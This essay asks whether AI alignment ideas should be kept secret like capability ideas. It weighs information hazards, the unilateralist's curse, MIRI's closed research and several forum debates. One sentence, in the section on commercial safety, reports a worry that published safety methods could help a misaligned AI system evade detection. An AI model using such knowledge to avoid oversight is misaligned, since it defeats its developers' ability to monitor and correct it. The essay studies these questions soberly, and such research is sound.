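# Should alignment ideas be kept secret for the same reasons as capability ideas?

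## The question and the exchange that raised it

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Many of them fear that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system, one that pursues something else, could kill everyone. Capabilities researchers try to build systems that can do more, or that do the same with less computing power. In alignment research, "timelines" means how long it will be until AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic if misaligned.

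A capability idea might be a better way to arrange the layers of a neural network, while an alignment idea might be a way to check whether a trained system is lying. Some researchers hold that capability ideas should be kept secret because publishing them would speed up AI development and leave less time to solve alignment. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to alignment ideas. An alignment idea can't make AI systems safer if the people building them never learn of it. But it is also an idea about how those systems work, and readers may use it in ways its author didn't intend.

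### What the case for secrecy assumes

Withholding a capability idea makes sense only if the idea works, others would use it, they would not soon find it themselves, and faster progress does harm.

Any of the four can fail. Many research ideas don't work when tried, and publishing a bad one may even slow the field down a little. Some sound ideas go unread, or readers decide they aren't worth testing. Rediscovery also limits the damage. If a competitor would have found and used the idea six months later anyway, publication can bring dangerous AI forward by six months at most, and probably by much less, since progress rarely depends on one idea alone. If, to use invented numbers, the idea has a one in ten chance of working and a one in two chance of being picked up, and rediscovery would take six months, the expected acceleration is at most 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 months, or about nine days.

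*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced the problem of rediscovery in 1939. Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, saw that a chain reaction could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell no one. He also correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he thought it likely that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

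The premise that faster progress does harm also needs an argument, because the leader in a technology might expect to become safer with every new discovery. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a military case where this expectation fails. Suppose a country's secrets leak, so it can't stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. Inventing faster then doesn't extend its lead, and both sides get more destructive weapons sooner. The country may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The premise is stronger for AI in one respect. The danger that concerns alignment researchers comes from the system itself, so a developer could cause it even if none of its secrets leaked.

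Bostrom also supplies terms for this kind of worry. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of his subtypes concern the form in which the information is shared. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can come from a general idea without any details. For example, the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already in print, because someone looking for a way to do harm has a huge number of possibilities to search through, and pointing out the most promising one shortens the search.

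Most capability ideas that people worry about are idea hazards. Some are attention hazards, for instance when a researcher points out that an old, neglected paper contains the missing piece. An alignment idea can also be either, since the definitions don't depend on what the author meant the idea for. Bostrom leaves aside the weighing of harms against benefits and does not claim that hazardous information should stay secret. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable.

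### The exchange

Tamsin Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, an organisation that works on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, she published a post about selection effects, which make the arguments people encounter unrepresentative of the arguments that exist.

One of these effects concerns "P(doom)", the forum's term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Leake says that some of the best arguments for a high P(doom) or short timelines would involve saying that an AI that kills everyone is easier to build than it looks, naming the problems that remain, and explaining how to combine the solutions. People who have such an argument keep it to themselves because it would help somebody build that AI, and Leake approves. She calls this kind of information an "exfohazard",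 meaning that it does harm when other people learn it. She warns readers who judge the risk by what others say in public that these arguments are left out, so what they hear sounds more reassuring than it should.

The LessWrong user jacob_cannell raised the question of symmetry in a reply (collected in *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*). He inverted Leake's template, writing that it is not that hard to build an AI that saves everyone: you solve some problems, combine the solutions, and lower your P(doom) accordingly. Lucius Bushnaq, who describes himself in his forum profile as a researcher at Apollo working on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained neural network), did not see the parallel. If someone had an idea for how to do alignment right, he asked, "why wouldn't they just talk about it?"

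jacob_cannell did not answer that question. He said instead that it was ridiculous to call world-conquering AI "not that hard", since the hard part is building anything more capable than humanity in the first place. Bushnaq found it perfectly coherent that superintelligence might need only some hacky change to the best public systems, run on hardware expected for 2025, and that OpenAI might or might not have noticed. Anyone who suspected as much would have good reason to say nothing, even about how hard the remaining obstacles were.

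If a simple hack is enough, jacob_cannell replied, many others will already have thought of it, so keeping it secret protects no advantage. He also argued that progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies current AI, is "completely smooth" because it comes mostly from hardware and from an enormous number of small innovations that depend on computing power. He counted even the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as one of these small innovations and thought it was quite predictable in advance.

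Bushnaq gave two answers. First, the secret-keeper need not be the only one with the idea, because Leake's argument requires only that some relevant developers have not yet worked out everything they could. That seems right, and it is a much weaker condition than uniqueness. Second, he said, complete smoothness would defeat Leake's argument, but only by denying that meaningful new capability ideas exist. It would not give anyone a reason to keep alignment ideas secret.

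### Three things that "symmetric" can mean

The thread slides between several claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

One claim is that hopeful arguments go missing from public debate just as frightening ones do. If so, the two omissions might roughly cancel out, and a reader could take the debate at face value. Bushnaq's question challenges this claim, and within the thread the challenge succeeds, because jacob_cannell never says what would keep hopeful arguments from being published. The claim could still come true if alignment researchers adopted secrecy themselves, and Leake later urged people to stop publishing AI research of any kind. It is also uncertain how much the filter matters. Another commenter agreed with Leake that it exists but attributed most low estimates of P(doom) to motivated reasoning, saying that people badly want to believe that they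 and everything they love will survive.

A different claim is that alignment ideas also shorten timelines. jacob_cannell's mirror image hints at this, because in it the reader lowers P(doom) *and* shortens timelines. He may simply have carried the part about timelines over from Leake's template, but it makes sense here because an AI that could save everyone would have to be very powerful, so evidence that it is easy to build is also evidence that powerful AI is near. The unintended advance in capabilities that an alignment idea causes is its spillover. Leake takes the possibility of spillover seriously. Discussing "cyborg" tools, which are meant to widen the channel between a human and an existing AI, she said that anything that helps people build powerful AI, including insights, can also help someone build a powerful unaligned AI.

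Spillover does not by itself show that an alignment idea should stay secret. Many researchers care about differential progress, which is how fast safety advances relative to capabilities, rather than the speed of either. Suppose that dangerous AI is 120 months away and a working alignment method is 132 months away, a shortfall of 12 months. Someone publishes an alignment idea that saves six months of alignment work and, through spillover, two months of capabilities work. Dangerous AI now arrives in 118 months and the alignment method in 126, so the outlook has improved even though timelines are shorter, because the shortfall has dropped to eight months. If the idea had instead saved six months of capabilities work and two of alignment work, dangerous AI would arrive in 114 months and the alignment method in 130, and the shortfall would have grown to 16 months. This calculation leaves out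 other uses of the lost months, such as passing laws, and someone who cares a great deal about those will want a better ratio of alignment to capabilities progress before publishing.

The claim that neither kind of idea matters much follows if progress is completely smooth in both fields, since secrecy then gains no time, publication saves nobody, and researchers may do as they like. But jacob_cannell asserted smoothness only for deep learning. Someone could agree with him and still think that alignment is waiting on a few insights. Publishing an alignment idea would then do a lot of good and its spillover into capabilities hardly any harm, so the two kinds of idea would call for different treatment. Smoothness is also not settled for deep learning. Researchers at MIT FutureTech report in *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the innovations they tested gave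 small gains, while those whose benefit grows with computing power account for most of the efficiency gained over a decade in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

### When several people hold the same idea

So far the argument has treated publication as one person's choice. But if others have reached the same idea, one person's silence does not keep it secret. When each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, it happens more often than it should, because the person with the most favorable view of it decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse."

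Suppose five researchers independently find the same capability idea, and publishing it would do harm, with a true value of −1 on some scale. They separately estimate that value at −1.8, −1.3, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. The average is −0.88, close to the truth. But the fifth researcher publishes because their own estimate is positive, so the restraint of the other four achieves nothing.

In the general model, each of *N* agents sees the true value *V* plus a random error, and acts if the result is positive. If *p* is the probability that a single agent wrongly sees a benefit, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The probability of a mistaken publication is then 29% with two agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though the agents are unselfish and their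 errors are unbiased. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse at auctions, which has the same structure. A winning bidder may well have paid too much, given that every other bidder valued the item at less.

The hydrogen bomb is one of the historical examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and printed it. They thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, and that ending the secrecy was worth helping countries that wanted the bomb.

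Bostrom and colleagues point out that the obvious remedy, talking it over first, may not be available for hazardous information, because disclosing it may be the very act in dispute. They suggest that someone who cannot consult the others set a higher bar, by asking what the idea would be worth to publish assuming everyone else who holds it has decided against. In a version of the model where ideas are as likely to be good as bad to publish, a single agent should publish whenever her estimate is above zero. With two agents the bar rises to 0.54, and with four to 1.

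To apply this rule she has to guess how many others have the idea, which is close to the question about rediscovery that Bushnaq and jacob_cannell disagreed about. If many people have it, somebody is more likely to publish it by mistake, but each publication does less damage because the idea would have come out soon anyway.

Critics think people overstate the unilateralist's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in any group of agents, even those who know about it and adjust. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their advice to conform.

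If publishing an alignment idea would help, the curse does no damage, since one or two overcautious holders will not stop a third from publishing it. If spillover makes publication harmful on balance, the idea's holders are in the same position as the five researchers above, or possibly a worse one. In the model, people are as likely to underestimate an idea's value as to overestimate it, but people who designed an idea to make AI safe will probably tend to overrate the good it does.

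## The case for keeping alignment ideas private too

Someone can believe that alignment ideas do a great deal of good and still want to keep them private. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, asks readers to share ideas about AI only in private, and only with alignment researchers they trust. She argues that publishing an alignment idea usually helps capabilities more than alignment, and that it is hard to know in advance which ideas are exceptions.

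### Finishing first

Leake thinks alignment researchers can be slow as long as they succeed before somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, without knowing how to align it. Leake's test for an idea is therefore whether it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. An idea that makes a real contribution to alignment still fails this test if it helps capabilities at least as much.

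She expects nearly all of them to fail. She thinks an aligned design is always just a few changes away from an unaligned one, and that no alignment plan fails harmlessly when people implement it badly. She also thinks people tend to implement plans badly unless they try very hard. A careless developer who borrows from a published plan may therefore end up with a powerful system that lacks the part that made it safe. Research on making AI understandable or helpful worries her even more, because anyone who builds AI can use that research, whatever their aims. She thinks OpenAI, for instance, would use new interpretability insights only to move faster towards disaster.

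Alignment researchers are at a disadvantage because an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence, and they are fewer and have much less money. Leake also suspects that people who focus on alignment tend to be better at working things out for themselves. If so, they need other people's ideas less and learn less from a publication than capabilities researchers do.

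That last step is doubtful. Someone with a capability idea can change the model, train it and see whether its scores improve. Nobody has a comparable test for a theory of how a trained system might come to deceive its developers. As one commenter on the post argued, alignment researchers therefore make mistakes more easily and have a greater need for colleagues who will point them out. Critics also draw the opposite conclusion from the imbalance in numbers, because such a small field can add only a little to capabilities.

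Leake argues that publishing an idea that helps capabilities more than alignment is harmful even if the effect is small, because the overall risk depends on many small contributions. Many authors would say their own idea is unlikely to matter, but she thinks this reasoning still applies to them, however far away superintelligence might be. She also argues that an idea can be more or less public, so it is better not to spread a dangerous one further even if many people already know it. Here she relies on what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Hardly anyone already concentrates on the concepts that would help them most, so reminding people of a concept can do harm, even if the reminder is a warning that the concept is dangerous.

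This reasoning works for an author who knows that her idea helps capabilities slightly more than alignment, but usually she won't know. The idea might just as well help alignment slightly more, in which case keeping it private does slight harm. One commenter accepted the test but not the default of staying silent, and said that people should publish whatever helps alignment more in expectation. Leake agreed, and explained that she was writing for people who overestimate the benefits of publishing or never weigh them at all. That position is much milder than her post, where she tells readers to post nothing rather than post ideas about AI.

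She does make exceptions for posts that improve people's judgement, or that persuade capabilities researchers that their plans for alignment won't work, and is glad to see them. When a commenter asked which kinds of alignment research were good to publish, she named work on what to aim an AI at, rather than how to make it pursue that aim. Her examples include decision theory, corrigibility (getting an AI to accept correction) and quantilizers, which choose at random among good options instead of looking for the best one. She added that even this work could backfire if an irresponsible company saw a quick profit in it. She thinks something similar happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Another commenter objected that theories of agency would also contribute a little to capabilities. Such theories could still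 pass her test, which weighs that contribution against the gain for alignment.

The proposal is weakest on what researchers should do instead of publishing. Leake admits that no infrastructure exists for sharing such research privately, and suggests that people keep their ideas to themselves or, if they find that too difficult, stop thinking about AI and do something else. Commenters offered designs for a private forum, such as one that records who reads each post and suspends accounts that read too many. But a member could photograph the screen, and a commenter on *Publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that any vetting or security protocol would stop a determined government. If such a government got in, the only outsiders to see the members' ideas would be the most capable and dangerous organisations.

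The most direct objection to Leake comes from a commenter who agrees with her that little research helps alignment alone, because nobody can think about aligning AI without thinking about AI. The commenter concluded that a civilisation that wants to get through this needs its best people to do their best thinking about AI, which they can't do under "paranoid secrecy." The commenter had been studying the basics of deep learning and writing posts about them, and thought that both the author and the readers now understood the technology a little better and would make better decisions. The commenter also asked where to draw the line. Music generators advance capabilities without being aimed at superintelligence, and some researchers build neural networks to model how primates see. The commenter asked whether the people doing such work should stop publishing, and whether Alan Turing should have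 kept quiet.

Leake could answer that every policy has hard cases and that Turing's readers were not close to building a superintelligence. Her reply to the main point is that silence would make alignment harder but not impossible, and that this is still better than the current habit of posting research by default. Whether silence is better depends mostly on how much current research helps alignment. Someone who thinks it helps almost not at all will agree that people should stop publishing it, but has an equally good reason to want them to stop doing the research. Anyone who thinks it helps a fair amount will need evidence of large spillovers before giving up the benefits of open discussion.

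### MIRI's closed research

A research organisation can avoid part of this problem, because its members can talk to each other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, announced in November 2018 that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default." Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because it would produce data on the consequences.

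MIRI calls its work "deconfusion," which means getting to the point where people can think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. In one of its examples, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, but a modern student isn't, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts and passed them on. MIRI hopes to do the same for words like "optimization" and "aiming," which it thinks are too vague for the precision needed to align a very powerful system.

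It is hard to say what such concepts will be good for. MIRI uses two comparisons to explain why this matters for publication.

MIRI says alignment insights might turn out to be like interval arithmetic. Computers round most numbers, and the rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic tracks these errors by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. If one quantity lies between 0.333 and 0.334 and another between 2.99 and 3.01, their product must lie between 0.333 × 2.99 = 0.99567 and 0.334 × 3.01 = 1.00534. This takes two multiplications instead of one, so nobody would adopt interval arithmetic for speed. The only reason to use it is the guarantee that the error is no larger than the user assumed. If alignment insights are like this, MIRI says it should spread them as widely as possible so that capabilities researchers adopt them.

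The other comparison is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still use them to think about their algorithms. Yet probability theory can't by itself tell a picture of a cat from other pictures, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. Nobody could have told in advance whether the theory would speed up AI. If alignment insights are like this, they may open new lines of capabilities research five or ten years later, and MIRI is much less sure that spreading them would do good.

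Since a researcher can't tell at the time which kind of insight she has, MIRI favours waiting to share it, possibly for a very long time. It treats many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless." This is the best reason for treating alignment ideas like capability ideas, because it applies even when the author is careful and the idea is good. A deep understanding of how to aim an optimizer may also be an understanding of how to build one.

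But the benefits are hard to foresee too. If nobody could have foreseen that probability theory would help with image recognition, nobody could have foreseen most of its other uses either, and a policy of waiting for a specific safety benefit would have held those back as well. MIRI concedes that the later it releases an idea, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to waste effort rediscovering it. It also says the worry about probability-like insights matters less if timelines are short, because a deep idea would have too little time to change how people build AI. So this argument gives less support to people who want secrecy because they think dangerous AI is close.

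MIRI's other main reason is that worrying about whether an idea is safe to share can inhibit researchers' thinking. Many of its staff noticed that they flinched away from insights when they hadn't yet considered the effects on capabilities. They usually hadn't, because doing so takes a lot of effort. When everyone understood in advance that nothing said at a retreat or in a certain room would leave it, they reported thinking more freely and having longer, more wide-ranging brainstorms. MIRI concluded that researchers who look only for ideas they could safely share with the whole world rule out those that are merely *probably* safe, which may well include the ones they need. A closed group can let people explore ideas before deciding whether to release them.

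MIRI's observation and the commenter's claim that good thinking fails under secrecy can both be true, because they concern different arrangements. MIRI's researchers could speak freely to colleagues every day, while most of Leake's readers have no such colleagues. The observation therefore supports privacy within a group, but not asking someone to keep quiet alone. It also rests on a small staff's reports about its own thinking, with no comparison group. People who have just come back from a retreat with interesting colleagues often feel that they thought well there, whatever the rule on disclosure.

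MIRI thought outsiders would get little from its early work anyway. It compares that work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered many electromagnetic effects by intuition and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations, and by the same reasoning most AI researchers could wait until somebody had condensed MIRI's half-formed thoughts. But Maxwell, as MIRI says, arrived at his equations by reading Faraday. If Faraday had shown his work only to colleagues at his own institution, Maxwell might never have seen it. MIRI answers that very few outsiders shared its interests, and that those who did could get in touch or apply for a job.

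MIRI itself expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, since fewer people could try working with it. Other groups would not benefit from its insights or be able to criticize them. Donors would have less information for deciding whether to support it, and secrecy would create chores and social friction. MIRI still predicted that the policy would speed up its research overall.

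### Time that extra researchers can't replace

Nate Soares, who announced MIRI's policy as its executive director, often heard researchers defend work that helps capabilities somewhat by saying it helps alignment more. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he argues that this is usually a bad trade, because some alignment work takes a fixed amount of time no matter how many people do it.

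He uses a toy model in which aligning an AGI, an AI as generally capable as a human, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them all in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is enough time to finish the long pieces. Now suppose that some research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work but brings AGI two years closer. Nine tenths of the work would be done, but AGI would arrive after 24 years, a year too early for the long pieces to be finished.

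An author who weighs the months of alignment work that publishing would save against the months of capabilities work it would save also has to ask which kind of alignment work it would save. Soares thinks that observing how current systems behave is easier to divide among many people than finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without spending years alone reworking the basic ideas. He also thinks that a field often grows up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation is skilled enough to understand the problem and young enough to approach it differently. If alignment needs three rounds of that, a few years of frantic work by thousands of people will not be enough.

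Soares doesn't reject all alignment research that might help capabilities. He is more favorable to agent foundations, the field Leake works in, because progress there saves the kind of time that is scarce and because few machine-learning researchers are paying attention to it. But he still wants people who work on it to withhold any large advance that seems especially likely to shorten timelines. He says an unusual idea is less likely than a mainstream one to speed up AI, but would speed it up by more if it did, since nobody else is about to have it. A mainstream idea is more likely to be found by somebody else a few months or years later. He advises caution with both.

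Two years is a lot, and Soares doesn't give the most important number, which is how much sooner AGI would arrive because of a typical piece of alignment research. One commenter asked him to quantify this and suspected that other effects, such as those on the attitudes of future AI developers, often outweigh the effect on timelines. If each publication brought AGI forward by nine days, to invent a number, about forty of them would use up the spare year in the model. That is reassuring for any one author but less so for a field that publishes far more than forty papers a year, which is why Leake insists that small harms add up.

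Another commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, and argued that engineers divide up their work much better, as the speed of technical progress in wartime shows. A defender replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve, and that large numbers of engineers will become useful once somebody has worked that out. So the disagreement is about whether alignment needs a theory. One reader found the argument persuasive if it does, but suggested that a "craft" of alignment might be enough for the systems of the day. Developers would use those systems to help align slightly more capable ones, and so on. If progress is gradual enough for that, people can do much of the work in parallel and a lost year matters less.

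Capabilities research might also have parts that adding people can't speed up. If so, and if spillover from alignment research affects only the parts that many people are already working on, timelines hardly change. The commenter who raised this guessed Soares would reply that building an unaligned AGI probably requires few or no new insights. That may well be right, but someone who believes it has less reason to worry about publishing insights of any kind, because it implies that developers can already manage without them.

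Secrecy can waste the time that Soares wants to protect. If the person who would have taken the next step in a long chain of reasoning is outside the group, progress stops until that person hears of the last step or works it out again. His argument is therefore strongest against publishing the practical research that he thinks is easy to divide up, but it is a poor reason to hide the slow theoretical work that he values most, unless everyone able to continue that work is already in the group.

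### Safety that sells

Leake and Soares worry about alignment research that teaches people how to build powerful AI. Alignment research can also give people a better reason to build it. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that practical alignment work makes AI systems more acceptable to customers, governments and the press, which makes it much easier to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) commercially. His example is RLHF, which helped ChatGPT succeed by making it more polite.

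That would be acceptable if alignment made superintelligence safe. Nielsen thinks it doesn't, because the main danger is the power such a system gives its users. Suppose a member of a doomsday cult asks for a virus that spreads like measles and is as lethal as Ebola. An aligned system built for consumers would refuse, but armies and intelligence agencies will want systems that don't, and others can retrain a system whose internal settings are public. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He concludes that controlling each system is only a subsidiary goal, and compares researchers who concentrate on it to a swimmer who trains only his arms.

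Nielsen calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety." Companies pay for it because they can't sell a product that misbehaves, so there will always be people to do it. They don't pay for institutions that can govern superintelligence, or for defences against the technologies it would make easy to develop. He advises people who care about safety to work on those instead. He judges work by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens the rest of society.

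Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, objected that a single superintelligence might come to dominate the world, in which case everything would depend on whether it was aligned. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a secondary goal and a well-supplied one. He added that the focus on alignment had probably brought superintelligence closer but also made it less likely that there would be only one, and he called the issue very complicated. A reader also objected that an aligned superintelligence could foresee which technologies were too dangerous and decline to develop them, and that a misaligned one might need no new technology to kill everyone if people had already put AI in charge of their robots and infrastructure. The reader's second objection seems to me harder to answer within Nielsen's framework, because it makes control of the systems decisive again.

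Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) propose a milder response to the commercial problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. They agree that alignment work has commercial as well as safety value, and recommend that governments and others acting in the public interest support specifically the work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. That would mean choosing among alignment projects rather than abandoning alignment.

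Nielsen is writing about which research people should do and doesn't recommend secrecy, but his argument might support it, since a company can't use an alignment method it has never heard of to make its product more attractive. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* raises the further worry that published safety methods may reach AI systems through their training data and help a misaligned system avoid detection. That worry would apply even if timelines were long. But if the market supplies alignment as reliably as Nielsen thinks, a company that needs a method will pay somebody to find it. The more commercially useful an alignment idea is, the sooner others are likely to rediscover it, and the less its author gains by keeping it private.

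## The case for publishing alignment ideas and withholding capability ideas

A capability idea can do harm no matter who uses it. If five companies are building powerful AI and the most careless of them learns a better training method, dangerous AI may come sooner, whatever the other four know. An alignment idea does good only if the people who build the most powerful system know about it and use it, and nobody can say yet which company or government that will be. An author who tells only a few trusted colleagues is counting on one of them to work there when the system is built, or at least to know someone who does.

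Few developers are near the frontier, so an author could write to all of them privately instead, but it would be hard to convince them of the idea. leogao, a commenter on Leake's post, pointed out that there are too many ideas, so researchers learn to ignore those without strong experimental evidence or the backing of somebody they respect. leogao offered this as reassurance that capabilities researchers will rarely act on a stray remark, but developers have the same reason to ignore an unsolicited alignment method. Publication lets other people test the method and helps an unknown author earn a reputation, which makes developers more likely to read the author's letters.

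Even a developer who believes a method works may not use it. Publishing the method then does less good, while any spillover into capabilities still does harm. In the earlier example, an idea saved six months of alignment work and two months of capabilities work. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the leading developer adopts the alignment part, because it makes products slower, while everybody adopts the part that makes products better. The expected saving in alignment work falls to 1.8 months, so publishing does slightly more harm than good. The argument from adoption is therefore strongest for methods that developers will want to use, or that governments can make them use.

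### Why the leader needs a lead

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), reaches different verdicts on different kinds of openness. He thinks openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good," at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other kinds. He is much more worried about openness about science and source code, which is where capability ideas belong. (He also discusses "openness about capabilities," but by that he means telling outsiders what AI systems can do, which needn't reveal how to build them.)

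He expects a little more openness to have only a modest effect on how fast AI develops. Unlike Leake, he worries mainly that it would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be near the front when somebody is about to build superintelligence.

In a close race, a developer can lose its lead by being careful. Bostrom imagines a developer that has a working system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. With a nine-month lead, the developer can do this work and stay ahead. If published capability ideas have cut the lead to three months, a less careful rival will overtake it before the work is finished. Safety measures that reduce performance create the same problem. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a comfortable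 lead can run the safe one and stay ahead.

When there are more competitors, one of them is also more likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, just as someone is more likely to publish a harmful idea by mistake when more people know it.

On this view, publishing alignment ideas and withholding capability ideas support each other. Withholding capability ideas keeps the leader's advantage from shrinking from nine months to three. Publishing alignment ideas might shorten the control work from six months to two, so that even a developer with a three-month lead would have time for it. Because the method is public, whichever developer is ahead can use it.

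Bostrom doesn't say how much spillover is "too much." An alignment idea that makes everyone's systems more capable can narrow the leader's advantage just as a published capability idea does. The argument also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety, and Leake doubts that OpenAI, for one, would do so. Bostrom also acknowledges that closed development makes it easier for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Someone who fears that outcome more than an accident could reasonably prefer a closer race.

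### How much a small field can add to a large one

Leake argues that alignment researchers can do harm by publishing ideas that are only reasonably good. In reply, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that at least ten times as many people were working directly on capabilities as on safety. He calculated that if both groups were equally able, moving every safety researcher to capabilities full time would speed up capabilities progress by less than 10%. If they instead kept working on safety but stopped publishing, and this slowed them down by half, the world would lose half its progress on safety. He concluded that publishing less is very hard to justify while there are so few safety researchers, unless they are much better at capabilities research than capabilities researchers are.

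His figures favor publishing by a wide margin, as an example with dangerous AI 120 months away shows. Assume, absurdly pessimistically, that safety researchers who publish help capabilities as much as if they worked on nothing else, while still getting all their safety work done. Capabilities then advance 10% faster, and dangerous AI arrives after about 109 months, all of which safety researchers spend working at full speed. If they keep their work secret, dangerous AI arrives after 120 months, but they work at half speed and get only 60 months of research done. For secrecy to do equally well, each safety researcher who publishes would have to contribute ten times as much to capabilities by accident as a capabilities researcher does on purpose.

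Greenblatt didn't measure the 50%, and the result depends heavily on it. If secrecy slows safety research by only 10%, the secret field does 108 months' worth of work, about the same as the open one. If secrecy slows safety research by a fraction *d*, and capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers ten to one, the two policies yield the same amount of safety research when the average safety researcher contributes 10 × *d* / (1 − *d*) times as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does. For a 5% slowdown, that is about half as much.

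But the assumption about spillover was unrealistic. If alignment research accidentally contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as full-time capabilities work would, capabilities advance only 1% faster and dangerous AI arrives after about 119 months. Publishing is then better if secrecy slows safety research by more than about 1%, and a smaller slowdown is hard to believe in any field whose members work in different places. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore holds even if secrecy slows safety research much less than he assumed, as long as alignment research isn't unusually useful to capabilities researchers.

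One commenter gave the example of RLHF, which they said let OpenAI turn its "weird text predictors" into a very generally useful product. Greenblatt was sceptical of the example, but agreed that safety researchers could shorten timelines substantially if they made advances that nobody else would have made, and if these did much more for profits and capabilities than the work of people pursuing those goals directly. He disputed that this happens. He found it plausible that people worried about AI safety had sped up AI a good deal, but by doing capabilities research themselves.

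Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher who replied to Leake, gives some reason to doubt that the two groups are equally able. He thinks the average alignment researcher is better at machine learning than the average capabilities researcher, though probably not better than those at the leading companies. He also suggests, though he doesn't believe it, that the field may tinker too much and think too little about its models, in which case a few careful thinkers could have an outsized effect. Either would raise the spillover per person, but by much less than a factor of ten, and a more competent researcher should be better at alignment too.

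Another reader objected to treating two research fields as black boxes and comparing them by multipliers, because this can discard what people already know about the fields. For example, it leaves out Soares's distinction between work that can be divided among many people and work that takes a fixed number of years. If a line of theoretical research needs 115 months and dangerous AI arrives after 109, the research won't be finished in time, however much other safety research gets done. Secrecy that kept dangerous AI 120 months away would leave enough time, but not if it also slowed the theorists by 10%, because their work would then take about 128 months.

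The calculation also concerns the field as a whole, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is safe to publish. Someone who has found a much better way to train large models can't justify publishing it by pointing out that there are few safety researchers.

### What the research is for

Chan begins his own argument by saying that we should expect research aimed at one problem to help more with that problem than with a related one. Anyone who thinks current alignment research is useful at all should therefore need a lot of persuading that it helps capabilities more.

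That is a sensible starting point, but people often miss their goal and achieve something else. Alchemists failed to make gold but learned a good deal about acids and distillation. If alignment is much harder than building powerful AI, as Leake believes, researchers who aim at alignment might mostly help to build powerful AI. Chan partly agrees. He thinks some research labelled alignment is basically capabilities research and the people doing it should perhaps stop.

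Chan's reply is better supported on how capabilities research gets done. Leake treats a good idea as the main thing a capabilities researcher needs. Chan says this leaves out the experiments that show whether the idea works, which he considers most of the job. Almost no capabilities researcher will act on an idea without them. An alignment paper might suggest a better network design, but someone still has to build the network, train it and compare it with the existing one. If the alignment researcher does all that, it is ordinary capabilities research, and Leake's readers mostly agree already that such results should stay private. Otherwise, the suggestion remains one of very many that nobody has tested.

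Chan also asked Leake for examples of alignment research that had turned out to help capabilities. He acknowledged that she might be reluctant to draw attention to them, but thought a few clear cases would probably persuade enough authors to hold back to make naming them worthwhile. If she didn't want to name them publicly, a trusted third party could check her list privately. He had the impression that very few capability insights, if any, had come from alignment research.

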